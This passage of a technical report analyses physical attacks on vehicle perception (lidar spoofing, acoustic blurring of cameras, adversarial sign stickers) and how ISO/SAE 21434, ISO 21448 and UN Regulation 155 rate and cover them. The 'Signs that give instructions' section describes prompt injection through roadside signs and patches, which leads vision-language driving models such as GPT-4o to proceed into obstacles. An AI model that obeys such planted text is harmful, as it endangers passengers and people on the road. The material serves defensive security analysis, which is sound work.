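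A lidar's interval is easier to guess than a message authentication code. A random guess at an *n*-bit code succeeds with a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which the designer can make as small as necessary by adding bits. The lidar's interval has few distinguishable values, and an attacker can send the receiver many of them at once.

Adding pulses would help, but it would also reduce safety by shortening the lidar's range. Eye protection limits the laser's power, so if a lidar sends *N* pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/*N* of the power. According to Sato and colleagues, the range then falls to roughly 1/√*N* of its original value. Sending four pulses instead of one would halve the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle, even when there is no attack, so a security engineer cannot make that decision alone.

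Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keep to two pulses and vary their relative strength as well as their spacing. For measurement *k*, the lidar chooses an interval Δ*t*<sub>k</sub> and a strength ratio *r*<sub>k</sub> at random. It accepts a received pair with interval Δ*t* and ratio *r* only if

|Δ*t* − Δ*t*<sub>k</sub>| ≤ τ and |*r* − *r*<sub>k</sub>| ≤ ε,

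where τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey.

The prototype kept 73% of its points under a flooding attack with the check, whereas every measurement failed without it and a pedestrian 40 metres away disappeared. The result is promising but preliminary. The team scanned the indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet authenticated pulses as they arrive. The team also tested the check only against the ordinary flooding attack, not the faster version that defeated the XT32.

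Relaying is harder to defend against because an attacker who catches the lidar's own pulses and sends them back late returns a correct fingerprint. Nonaka and colleagues accept that this would need a separate defence. A freshness value lets a receiver detect a delayed braking request, but a lidar can't reject an echo for being late because it uses the delay to measure distance. Since the relay can only add delay, it can't create a false object closer to the lidar than the attacker's device.

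Once false pulses have replaced the echoes, later software has little usable data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise and recovers the scene from the full received signal instead. The noise is easier to detect than to repair, and Sato's team recommends that vehicle companies check for it and have the car respond, for instance by slowing down.

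How well a lidar's protection works also depends on the detection software. Even with randomised timing, injected cars still fooled a detector trained on Lyft data in 90% of cases and one trained on nuScenes data in every case, compared with 16% for one trained on Waymo data. The Lyft and nuScenes versions would report a car from as few as ten points, which made them hard to blind but easy to fool with a car that wasn't there. A lidar supplier can't identify this trade-off from the lidar alone, so whoever trains the detector also has to know about the attack.

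### Sound in a camera's stabiliser

Micro-machined motion sensors contain a tiny mass on springs. When the sensor accelerates or turns, the mass lags behind, and the electronics convert its displacement into a reading. Sound near the mass's natural frequency makes it resonate, so small pushes from the air add up to a displacement that the electronics cannot distinguish from real movement. Earlier researchers had learned to control the resulting false reading quite precisely.

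*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2021) examined how that false reading affects a camera. Many cameras have a stabiliser that uses a motion sensor to counteract shaking. It may shift the lens, move the whole camera or correct the image in software. If sound makes the sensor register a movement to the left, the stabiliser compensates to the right. Because the camera is actually still, the compensation blurs the picture.

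The size of the blur follows from simple mechanics. With a false acceleration *a* during an exposure of length *T*, the stabiliser corrects for a displacement of *aT*²/2. For an object at distance *u* and a lens of focal length *F*, the image smears over a length of

*L* = *FaT*²/(2*u*).

Doubling the exposure time therefore quadruples the blur, which suggests that a camera using long exposures at night would be more vulnerable to the attack than the same camera at noon.

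Before using any sound, the team tested whether blur alone could cause dangerous mistakes. They applied an image editor's motion-blur filters to road photographs and ran YOLO V3, a common object detector, on the results. Its confidence in detecting one car fell from 0.997 to 0.919 with slight blur, and with medium blur it no longer detected the car. It also detected a person in an empty part of the image with a confidence of 0.902. In another photograph, it classified a car as a person with a confidence of 0.969.

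The full attack searches for a blur that hides, creates or changes an object, then works back to the sensor readings that would produce it. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to study, but no knowledge of the detector beyond its output. The attack worked against four academic detectors and the one in Apollo. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, put its success rate in making detectors fail at nearly 100%. They also note that its main limit is short range, because such attacks have used ultrasound, which fades quickly in air.

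Their own experiment used audible sound, which travels farther, on a webcam without a stabiliser. The detection rate fell by nearly 10% in two low-frequency bands. But they had fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the vibration did not have to cross any air. The test shows that a camera without a stabiliser can still be vulnerable, but it doesn't establish the range at which a car's camera would be in danger.

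The review *SoK* (2025) describes an adversarial patch that works only when sound blurs the camera's view of it, so inspecting the patch with an undisturbed camera would reveal nothing wrong. *Banshee* (2026) instead uses sound against cameras on motorised mounts to make the tracking software switch from its target to another object.

Ji and colleagues consider placing the loudspeaker at the roadside, on the outside of the car, or inside it, where the attacker takes over a speaker the car already has. The last option is not strictly a physical perception attack, because the attacker first breaks into the electronics. It is also the hardest to see on a network diagram, because sound from the infotainment system can reach the camera through the cabin air even if the two have no network connection or a gateway blocks every message between them.

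### Inputs on and off the drawing

Ultrasonic parking sensors are designed to receive sound. They send out a chirp and time the echo, much as a lidar does with light. Yan, Xu and Liu reported weaknesses in these sensors at the Def Con hacker conference in 2016, in a study of contactless attacks on self-driving vehicles that Sato and colleagues cite. Curran and colleagues consider spoofing ultrasonic sensors feasible. Timing a false echo should be far easier than for a lidar, because an echo from one metre away takes about 6 milliseconds by sound and 7 nanoseconds by light.

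A lidar, for its part, has an unintended input. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, disturbed lidars with electromagnetic interference, which couples into the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. What matters for the analysis is therefore the pairing of a signal with a sensor:

| Signal and sensor | Would a list of interfaces include it? | Who has to know | Control that fits |
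|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light into a lidar | Yes, at the aperture | Lidar maker and developer of the detector | Randomised timing, coded pulses, a safe response to noise |
| Ultrasound into a parking sensor | Yes, at the receiver | Sensor maker and developer of the parking function | Coded chirps in principle, comparison with another sensor |
| Sound into a camera's motion sensor | Probably not | Makers of the motion sensor, the camera and the car | Damping, filtering, comparison with the image |
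| Radio energy into a lidar's circuits | Probably not | Lidar maker | Shielding and filtering |

Published threat models tend to focus on the inputs that sensors are designed to receive. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats sensor input as one of three attack surfaces, along with the data and the model, so its framework can cover the lidar attack. It lists cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors as the sensors that observe the surroundings. The list doesn't include components inside these sensors, such as the motion sensor in a camera's stabiliser, so an analyst working from it would have no reason to check how that motion sensor responds to sound.

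No single supplier has all the relevant information either. The maker of the motion sensor knows its natural frequency, but may not know that a customer will put it in a camera that helps to brake a car. The camera maker knows about the stabiliser and thinks of it as a way to get a clear image. The developer of the detector receives blurred frames and may not know that the camera has a stabiliser. Only the car maker can put these facts together, and only if it asks its suppliers how their parts respond to signals they were never meant to receive. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues say that camera developers have not examined the wider range of frequencies such attacks can use.

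If the analyst finds the channel, the two readings of integrity from the road-patch case again lead to different conclusions. A false laser pulse can count as tampering because it comes from the wrong sender and replaces the lidar's own echo. The motion sensor has no sender to impersonate. The sound physically moves its mass, and the electronics measure that displacement correctly, so the false motion is a compromised asset only if integrity means accuracy.

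The controls also differ between lidar and motion sensors. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that sensors offer few opportunities for authentication. Pulse coding is one, and it is possible because lidar transmits a signal that it can mark as its own, which a motion sensor does not. Acoustic foam or a stiffer housing weakens all sound, and a filter removes readings outside the range of normal camera movement, but neither identifies an attacker. If a false reading resembles ordinary shaking, the filter lets it through. *Banshee* adds that acoustic isolation increases weight and cost, and that a loud enough signal may still get past it.

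That paper's more selective defence estimates the camera's movement from successive images and compares it with the motion sensor's reading. The two normally agree, so when an attack makes them diverge, the system can limit how fast the mount turns. This lowered the attack's success rate. Like the map check for false lanes, the defence detects a contradiction between two sources but does not identify who caused it.

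Safety engineers might find these channels sooner than security analysts, since they already test parts under vibration and electromagnetic interference. A camera that blurs under engine vibration would fail such a test, even if the test wasn't designed to find attacks. But the tests cover the conditions that engineers expect on the road, and an attacker looks for frequencies and strengths outside that range. The modules in *PhantomLiDAR* were vulnerable despite strict electromagnetic compatibility testing.

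## Adversarial signs and patches, and how their feasibility is rated

Attacks on lidar and motion sensors need a laser, a loudspeaker or similar equipment close to the car, but an attack on traffic-sign recognition may need only a colour printer. The attacker computes a pattern that makes a neural network miss a sign, or report one that isn't there, then prints it on a sticker or poster and leaves it where cars will pass. Researchers have published such patterns since 2017, but have mostly tested them on research software. To rate the feasibility of these attacks, a security analyst needs to know whether the patterns also work on cars on sale to the public.

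### Stickers tested on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs. Later studies each tested at most one car model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS symposium in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four from a list of five: the 2023 versions of the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they tested, and they call the cars C1 to C4.

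Because outsiders cannot see a car maker's recognition software, the team designed its stickers on two freely available detectors and tested whether they would also fool the cars. It used three published methods, all meant to hide a sign from a detector. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph signs, with C2 recognising both. The five pairings of car and sign, tested with three methods and two detectors, gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park. An attack counted as a success if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

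In 28 of the 30 combinations the sticker failed every time. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the stop sign on C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on detectors or cars for which the patterns had not been designed:

| Method | Success on unfamiliar targets in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
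|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

A high success rate in the laboratory is a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a particular car model, because the method with the best published results never worked in the team's tests and the one with the worst worked perfectly on one car. The team estimates that its results cover at least a third of the American cars sold with sign recognition in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by the brands involved, and the team tested only one model from each brand.

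The failures in this test also only left the driver uninformed. A car that brakes for signs by itself could drive past one. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) simulated such a car approaching a stop sign at 85 km/h. It stopped about four metres before the normal sign and ten metres beyond the altered one.

### Cars that remember signs

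Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars store the type and position of a detected sign and keep this information until they pass that position.

To defeat such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. Then

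P(sign stays hidden) = *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, and P(fake sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the fake sign 97%.

The team applied a version of this calculation to its outdoor measurements of printed signs with research detectors. RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. On unfamiliar detectors, SIB's success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the prediction that faking a sign would be easier than hiding one on those cars is untested.

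Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance. All six attacks failed on C1, the only car without memory, and the car that the stickers fooled, C2, has it.

The slow test speed also helped the cars by giving them more chances to detect the sign. The number of chances is *m* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so stickers that failed on the car park roof might do better on a road. The formula also treats the chances as independent, although the same sticker in the same light will tend to succeed or fail repeatedly. That would make hiding a sign easier than the formula implies, and faking one harder.

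An analyst should give hidden signs and fake signs separate attack paths, because the car's memory of signs affects the two attacks differently. Remembering a sign helps the car when a lorry briefly blocks its view, and also protects it when an attacker hides the sign. But it exposes the car to fake signs, because the car remembers those too.

### Signs that give instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and responds in text. Because such a model can read words in an image, an attacker may be able to control the car by placing written instructions in view of its camera.

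*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that a sign saying "Proceed" failed to change a simulated car's decision to stop for pedestrians, but the same word in different colours succeeded. The paper automates the search for effective signs. Its method generates short phrases with a language model, uses the target model's answers to select the phrases that work, and then optimises the colours. The attacker must be able to query the target model but does not need access to its internals.

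The driving attack targeted DriveLM, a method that asks a model a series of questions about the camera images before the model chooses an action. With GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action on 82% of images that the search had not used, against 2% without a sign. With the smaller open model InternVL, that action occurred on 51% of images with a sign and 33% without one, so much of the apparent success was ordinary error.

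The team also printed its signs and put them in front of a small robotic car whose way was blocked by a second robot. It scored the decisions that the models made from the car's camera images:

| Model | Chose to proceed, no sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

One GPT-4o answer referred to the possible collision, but the decision was still to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM. Using these languages could make an attack less obvious to people nearby.

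Other models have shown the opposite weakness, ignoring helpful instructions as well as misleading ones. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on image editing and robot manipulation. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions in the images, but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A car that behaved this way would ignore a malicious "turn right", but also the same words on a sign directing traffic around a roadblock. The team then had one model transcribe the writing in the scene and another judge whether to obey it. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful instructions and still none of the misleading ones. The result is encouraging, although the tests did not involve driving.

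*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that clearly written malicious instructions barely changed the planned path of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The instructions were in the model's text prompt, however, so the test does not show how the model would respond to the same words on a road sign.

Attacks can also use computed patterns instead of words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed such patterns on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in a simulator. Three vision-language driving models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the patterns. On the highway, that action was a right turn towards a concrete barrier. Each pattern took about 6,000 queries to a model, which an attacker could make at home before visiting the road.

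Written instructions do not fit well with either reading of integrity discussed for the road patch. Nobody has tampered with the image, and the model has read the words correctly, so its perception is accurate. The mistake is to treat the sign as having authority that it lacks. An analyst could list the driving decision as the asset, or add authenticity as a property of signs, meaning that the words come from someone entitled to direct traffic. But the car has no way to check who is entitled to do so. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication presumes a known set of trusted people, and on a public street a stranger holding a sign may be a road worker whom the car ought to obey. They conclude that the car has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation.

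### Is a poster a "physical" attack?

A patch or sign included in the TARA needs a feasibility rating. Breier and Hou show that this rating can depend on which of the three example methods in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 is used. They study hardware attacks, such as reading a secret key from a chip's power consumption, and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. This report extends their analysis to printed patches, so the patch ratings here are illustrations, not published results.

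The simplest method considers only the *attack vector*, the kind of access that the attacker needs. The second uses a formula from the software industry's Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS):

*E* = 8.22 · *V* · *C* · *P* · *U*.

*V* stands for the attack vector, *C* for the attack complexity, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and *U* for whether a user has to do something. Each is a number below 1, and a higher *E* means an easier attack. An *E* of 1.05 or less gives a very low rating.

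For a physical vector, *V* is 0.20. The other three numbers multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* can never exceed 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91. Every physical attack is therefore very low on both methods, however easy it is in practice:

| Attack vector | Rating by vector alone | Risk value if the impact is severe | Highest possible *E* under CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 5 | 3.89 |
| Adjacent | Medium | 4 | 2.84 |
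| Local | Low | 3 | 2.52 |
| Physical | Very low | 2 | 0.91 |

In CVSS, a physical attack requires the attacker to touch or handle the vulnerable component, for example by soldering wires to an ECU. Putting a sticker on a stop sign is physical in the everyday sense, but the attacker touches only the sign, and the vulnerable software may be in a car that is still miles away.

The other categories don't fit well either. "Adjacent" suggests the right distance, but in CVSS it refers to a shared network or a short-range radio link. "Local" covers a user opening a malicious file, which is a fair analogy for a camera capturing a malicious sign. Even "network" is conceivable, since Fernandez and colleagues consider an attacker who can compromise a digital advertising display. Someone might do that from another country, although light still carries the pattern over the last few metres to the car.

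One argument for keeping the low rating is that an attacker has to go to the site or find a display to hijack, and a printed patch works in only one place. But the patch can affect every susceptible car that passes, whereas an attacker who must handle the electronics usually has to repeat the work on each car. Breier and Hou also argue that the need for physical access affects a threat's feasibility but is no reason to exclude the threat.

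Classifying the patch as anything other than physical moves it out of the lowest feasibility band. Under CVSS, this is true even for a complex attack that needs no privileges or user action, for which *E* is about 1.44 with a local vector and 1.62 with an adjacent one. Neither method is a sound basis for rating patches, because none of the four attack-vector categories describes a patch and the choice among them can raise the risk value from 2 to as much as 5.

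### The inventor and the follower

The third method adds up points for the *attack potential* that an attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack and a lower feasibility rating. Here are the standard's example values, as Breier and Hou list them, with two illustrative scores for a patch:

| Factor | Example values | Illustration 1: first inventor | Illustration 2: reuse of a published pattern |
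|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 |
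| **Sum** | | **36** | **1** |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | Very low | High |
| Risk value, severe impact | | 2 | 5 |
| Risk value, moderate impact | | 1 | 3 |

In the first illustration, several experts spend up to six months on the attack. They use some restricted information about the car and specialised equipment, and have moderate access to a suitable site. In the second, a layman downloads a pattern that is known to work, prints it and puts it up on a public road within a day. The patch and its effect on the car are the same in both cases.

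The severe rating suits a car that acts on what it perceives, such as one that steers by the lane lines or brakes for signs. A dashboard display that omits a speed limit might deserve only a moderate rating. According to Breier and Hou, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. By that threshold, the risk from the follower's patch needs reducing whether the impact is severe or moderate, while the risk from the inventor's patch does not. A published analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues rates a sticker's feasibility as medium, which is between the ratings for the inventor and the follower.

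The inventor's rating is less certain than a score of 36 suggests, because the scale adds 13 points when the time needed rises from one month to six. If the team finishes in a month, the score is 23 and the rating is low. If a single expert does it in a month with public information, which is plausible for open software like OpenPilot, the score is 18 and the rating is medium.

The follower's rating is much harder to change. If the follower targeted a specific victim who rarely passes the site, the window would be difficult, but the sum would still be only 10. The rating also depends little on the assumption that the follower is a layman. Wang and colleagues tested three methods, none of which had public code, so they had to rebuild them from the papers and consult the original authors. Suppose an expert needs a month for that, with public information, an easy window and ordinary equipment.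 The sum is then 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, and the feasibility rating is still high.

Breier and Hou find the same effect in hardware. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb an ECU as it checks its software. The attack scores 27 for a first attacker and 11 for a follower with unlimited access, so its feasibility rating rises from very low to high. Vehicles can stay on the road for well over a decade, which gives followers plenty of time. Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating the follower, unless evidence shows that the attacker would have to repeat the preparatory work for each unit.

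For patches, the evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that this rule holds only in part. An attacker cannot count on a pattern that works on one car model to work on another, or even on a pattern for stop signs to work on speed-limit signs for the same car. The score of 1 therefore applies only where someone has found a pattern that works on the model in question, as the team did for C2's stop-sign recognition. However, cars of the same model that run the same software should share its weaknesses, so an attacker should not need to find a new pattern for each car.

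Testing which patterns work on a model also takes little time. Wang and colleagues tested 14 signs in just over two hours per model, and an attacker with a rented car and printed patterns could do the same. A manufacturer could run the test too, and has reason to, because Breier and Hou's rules give no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated. Three days of failed attacks at road speed would justify a low feasibility rating better than an assumption about how clever the attacker must be.

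### Attacks that the car does not detect

All five factors concern the effort an attack takes, and none covers whether the car would detect it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) demonstrates this gap with attacks on a simulated lane-keeping system. The attacks target the vehicle's internal network, not the road, but the paper criticizes the scoring method itself, so its criticism applies equally to patches.

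The attacker records normal network traffic, learns how the reported lane position usually changes, and slowly adds a false offset that stays within that usual variation. The simulated car left its lane for 9.2 seconds, while none of seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples. Cruder attacks, such as sending random values, also pushed the car out of its lane, but at least one monitor detected each of them far more often. The standard's method gives the stealthy attack and four of the cruder ones the same risk value of 5.

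The proposed correction multiplies impact and feasibility by the share of the attack that goes undetected:

*R*<sub>det</sub> = 1 + *I* · *F* · *E*<sub>d</sub>, where *E*<sub>d</sub> = 1 − (alarm rate of the best monitor).

*I* and *F* are the numerical values of impact and feasibility, and their product is 4 when impact is severe and feasibility is high. The value for the stealthy attack stays at 4.91, while the value for the attack using random values drops to 1.01.

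A patch would probably keep nearly all of its value too. Network monitors check for messages that are missing, malformed or inconsistent with the car's normal behaviour. Under a patch attack every message is genuine, and a false lane can change as smoothly as a real one. If the monitors detect nothing, *E*<sub>d</sub> is 1 and illustration 2 stays at 5. The value would fall only if the car had a monitor suited to the attack, such as one that compares the perceived lane or sign with a map.

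People may notice attacks that the monitors miss. Romano Martinez and colleagues observe that drivers can often spot stickers or odd lighting on a sign, which limits the danger in a car with an attentive driver, but not in a car without one. Attackers can also make the changes less noticeable, as with the road patch that resembled an ordinary repair, or use a display and remove it afterwards.

The corrected formula also has a weakness, because it lowers the risk value when an attack triggers an alarm, even if nothing responds to the alarm. One of the cruder attacks froze the reported lane position and sent the simulated car as much as 64 metres off course. The attack's risk value still falls from 5 to 2.35, because the best monitor flagged 66% of the samples. An alarm reduces the risk only if the car or the driver can act on it in time, and the collision warnings in the Camry tests came too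 late for that.

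## What the standards and UN Regulation 155 assign to each process

A manufacturer rates the feasibility of only those attacks it has decided to analyse, and standards and regulations influence that decision. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, specifies which causes of an accident it covers and which it leaves to security analysts. UN Regulation 155 makes security analysis a legal duty and lists threats that every manufacturer must consider.

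### The boundary of ISO 21448

In the scope clause, ISO excludes "cybersecurity threats" without explaining what counts as one. It also excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. That would describe a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, but hardly a stranger who paints the road, since the stranger isn't using the system.

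A SOTIF team can interpret "cybersecurity threats" narrowly, as interference with the car's electronics, or widely, as any deliberate attack. The security team has its own choice between the tampering and accuracy readings of integrity. If the two teams choose independently, there are four possible outcomes for the road patch:

| | SOTIF team excludes only interference with electronics | SOTIF team excludes every deliberate attack |
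|---|---|---|
| Security team uses the tampering reading | SOTIF team analyses the patch | Nobody analyses the patch |
| Security team uses the accuracy reading | Both teams analyse the patch | Security team analyses the patch |

The patch can go unanalysed even if both teams follow their own standards. The security analyst finds only genuine messages and unaltered data, and the SOTIF engineer stops the analysis on finding that an attacker is involved. The teams would notice the gap only if they compared their interpretations.

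The introduction to ISO 21448 has an overview table that matches causes of hazardous events to standards. An altered lane marking fits at least four of its rows:

| Cause of the hazardous event | Standards that ISO lists | Why an altered marking could belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence | ISO 21448 | The network mistakes a stain for a lane line |
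| Impact from the vehicle's surroundings, such as passive infrastructure or weather | ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series and others | Lane markings are passive infrastructure |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 and the ISO 26262 series | The person who altered the marking may be a road participant |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | The attacker deliberately exploits the network's sensitivity |

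Some overlap is normal, because the table lists both internal and external causes, and many accidents require both. In the low-sun example, the camera's limits are the internal cause and the sun is the external one. The altered marking is harder to place because one of its rows belongs to a different standard, and ISO doesn't say which row takes priority. ISO presents the table as an illustration, so the table can't resolve what the scope clause leaves unclear.

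The misuse row is the weakest fit. A note in the standard's introduction excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation" from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paint on the road changes what the car does, but nobody has altered the car, so an engineer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. An engineer would find it harder to argue that the act is unforeseeable, because Tencent published its sticker test three years before the standard came out.

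The security row applies to the patch only under the accuracy reading, because the row depends on the word "vulnerabilities". Under the tampering reading, only the rows that ISO 21448 covers apply to the patch.

The surroundings row also includes electromagnetic interference, for which ISO lists several standards on electrical disturbances. The radio attack on lidars in *PhantomLiDAR* could go in this row or the security row. A safety engineer might wrongly consider the attack dealt with once the lidar has passed its electromagnetic compatibility tests.

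### Regulation 155 and its list of threats

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for approving vehicles with regard to cybersecurity. It covers most kinds of road vehicle that have at least one ECU. In countries that apply it, an authority may grant this approval only if the manufacturer has assessed the risks, protected the vehicle against them and tested the protection.

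The regulation defines "threat" broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. A road patch that steers a car into oncoming traffic clearly meets that definition. The regulation's definition of cybersecurity is much narrower, covering protection of vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that the patch threatens the lane-keeping function but no component.

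Annex 5 lists about 70 examples of vulnerabilities and attack methods, most of which concern servers, communication channels, software updates and data. None mentions a road marking, a traffic sign, a camera or a lidar. These five entries come closest, and the last two columns show whether their mitigations would work against a physical perception attack:

| Entry and threat | Mitigation in the annex | Sticker or road patch | Laser aimed at a lidar |
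|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1: False messages from an impersonator, including satellite-navigation messages | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | No: a marking has no sender to verify | Partly, if an echo counts as a message and the lidar codes its pulses |
| 16.3: Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems that have remote access | No | No |
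| 20.3: Circumventing monitoring systems, for example by tampering with messages | Access control, plus a remark that correlating data sources could help | Access control would not, but a comparison with a map might | Access control would not, but a comparison with a camera or radar might |
| 24.1: Denial of service, for example by flooding a CAN bus | Detect the attack and recover from it | No | Partly: the car could detect flooding and slow down |
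| 32.1: Manipulating hardware or the information that a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | No | No |

Entry 16.3 sounds closest to an attack on a sensor, but its wording is ambiguous. If "short range wireless" describes the sensors as well as the systems, the entry covers only wireless sensors, such as those that measure tyre pressure. If it describes only the systems, any sensor could count, including a lidar. The neighbouring entries are about remote keys and telematics, which favours the narrower interpretation. Under either interpretation, the mitigation would do little to protect a lidar, because its aperture lets in light without giving anyone remote access.

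The example in entry 32.1 is a magnet that tampers with a Hall-effect sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor measures a magnetic field, from which a vehicle can work out how fast a part is turning. The magnet changes the field, so the resulting information is wrong even though the sensor measures the field correctly. UNECE therefore accepts, in one case, that an attacker can manipulate a sensor's information by changing what the sensor measures. This supports the accuracy reading, and anyone who says that deceptive road markings fall outside cybersecurity has to explain how they differ from the magnet.

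One possible explanation is that the attacker has to bring the magnet right up to the gearbox, so a cover or seal might prevent the attack. The person who lays a road patch never approaches the car. The magnet example is also missing from the part of the annex that pairs threats with mitigations, where entry 32.1 mentions only hardware such as an unauthorised device added to the vehicle.

Of the five measures, only correlating data sources, suggested beside entry 20.3, could expose a sticker. It resembles the map check that Sato and colleagues proposed for false lanes. But UNECE says only that correlation "could" help, while it uses "shall" for most of the annex's mitigations. A perception engineer would also have little reason to look there, because the nearby entries are about falsifying a vehicle's own records, such as its mileage.

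Signs with written instructions more closely match entry 6.1, which covers accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source. This fairly describes a car that obeys a stranger's "Proceed" sign. The annex again requires the manufacturer to verify the authenticity of messages, but a car cannot do that for such a sign.

### When a risk is not on the list

None of the mandatory mitigations in those entries would stop a sticker, but the manufacturer's duties go beyond the annex. Its risk assessment must cover the listed threats and "any other relevant risk". If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient for an identified risk, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one. So once the risk assessment includes a road patch, the manufacturer must protect the car in proportion to the risk, even if message authentication does not help.

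A manufacturer can leave the patch out of its assessment more easily than a listed threat. UNECE expressly tells authorities to refuse approval if a manufacturer has not considered all the listed threats. For an unlisted attack, the authority would have to show that the risk was relevant and that the assessment was not, in the regulation's word, "exhaustive". The manufacturer could plausibly reply that the patch falls outside the definition of cybersecurity.

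The feasibility rating also affects what the authority tests. The authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. If the analyst has rated a printed patch as a physical attack, the authority may never test a car against it. It would be more likely to do so if the analyst had rated how feasible the attack is for someone copying a published pattern.

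After approval, manufacturers must monitor vehicles on the road for attacks, report the results to the authority at least once a year, and provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. To analyse a patch attack, an investigator would need stored camera images, since a log of network messages would be of little help.

Other European bodies agree that vehicle approval leaves some risks uncovered. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (January 2026) assessed 107 risks on behalf of EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It concluded that current approval rules address many of the top risks but cannot cover all of them. Sensing systems are one of its seven risk categories. However, it emphasises the risk that suppliers might act under pressure from a foreign government, so it only weakly supports the view that the rules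 neglect attacks with stickers and lasers.

### Guidance that names the attacks

The clearest official statement is in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA calls the manipulation of sensor data "an emerging area of cybersecurity" and asks manufacturers to consider false GPS signals, modified road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, camera blinding, and the "excitation of machine learning false positives". The last item means making a network detect something that isn't there, and NHTSA cites Tencent's test on the Tesla in a footnote to it.

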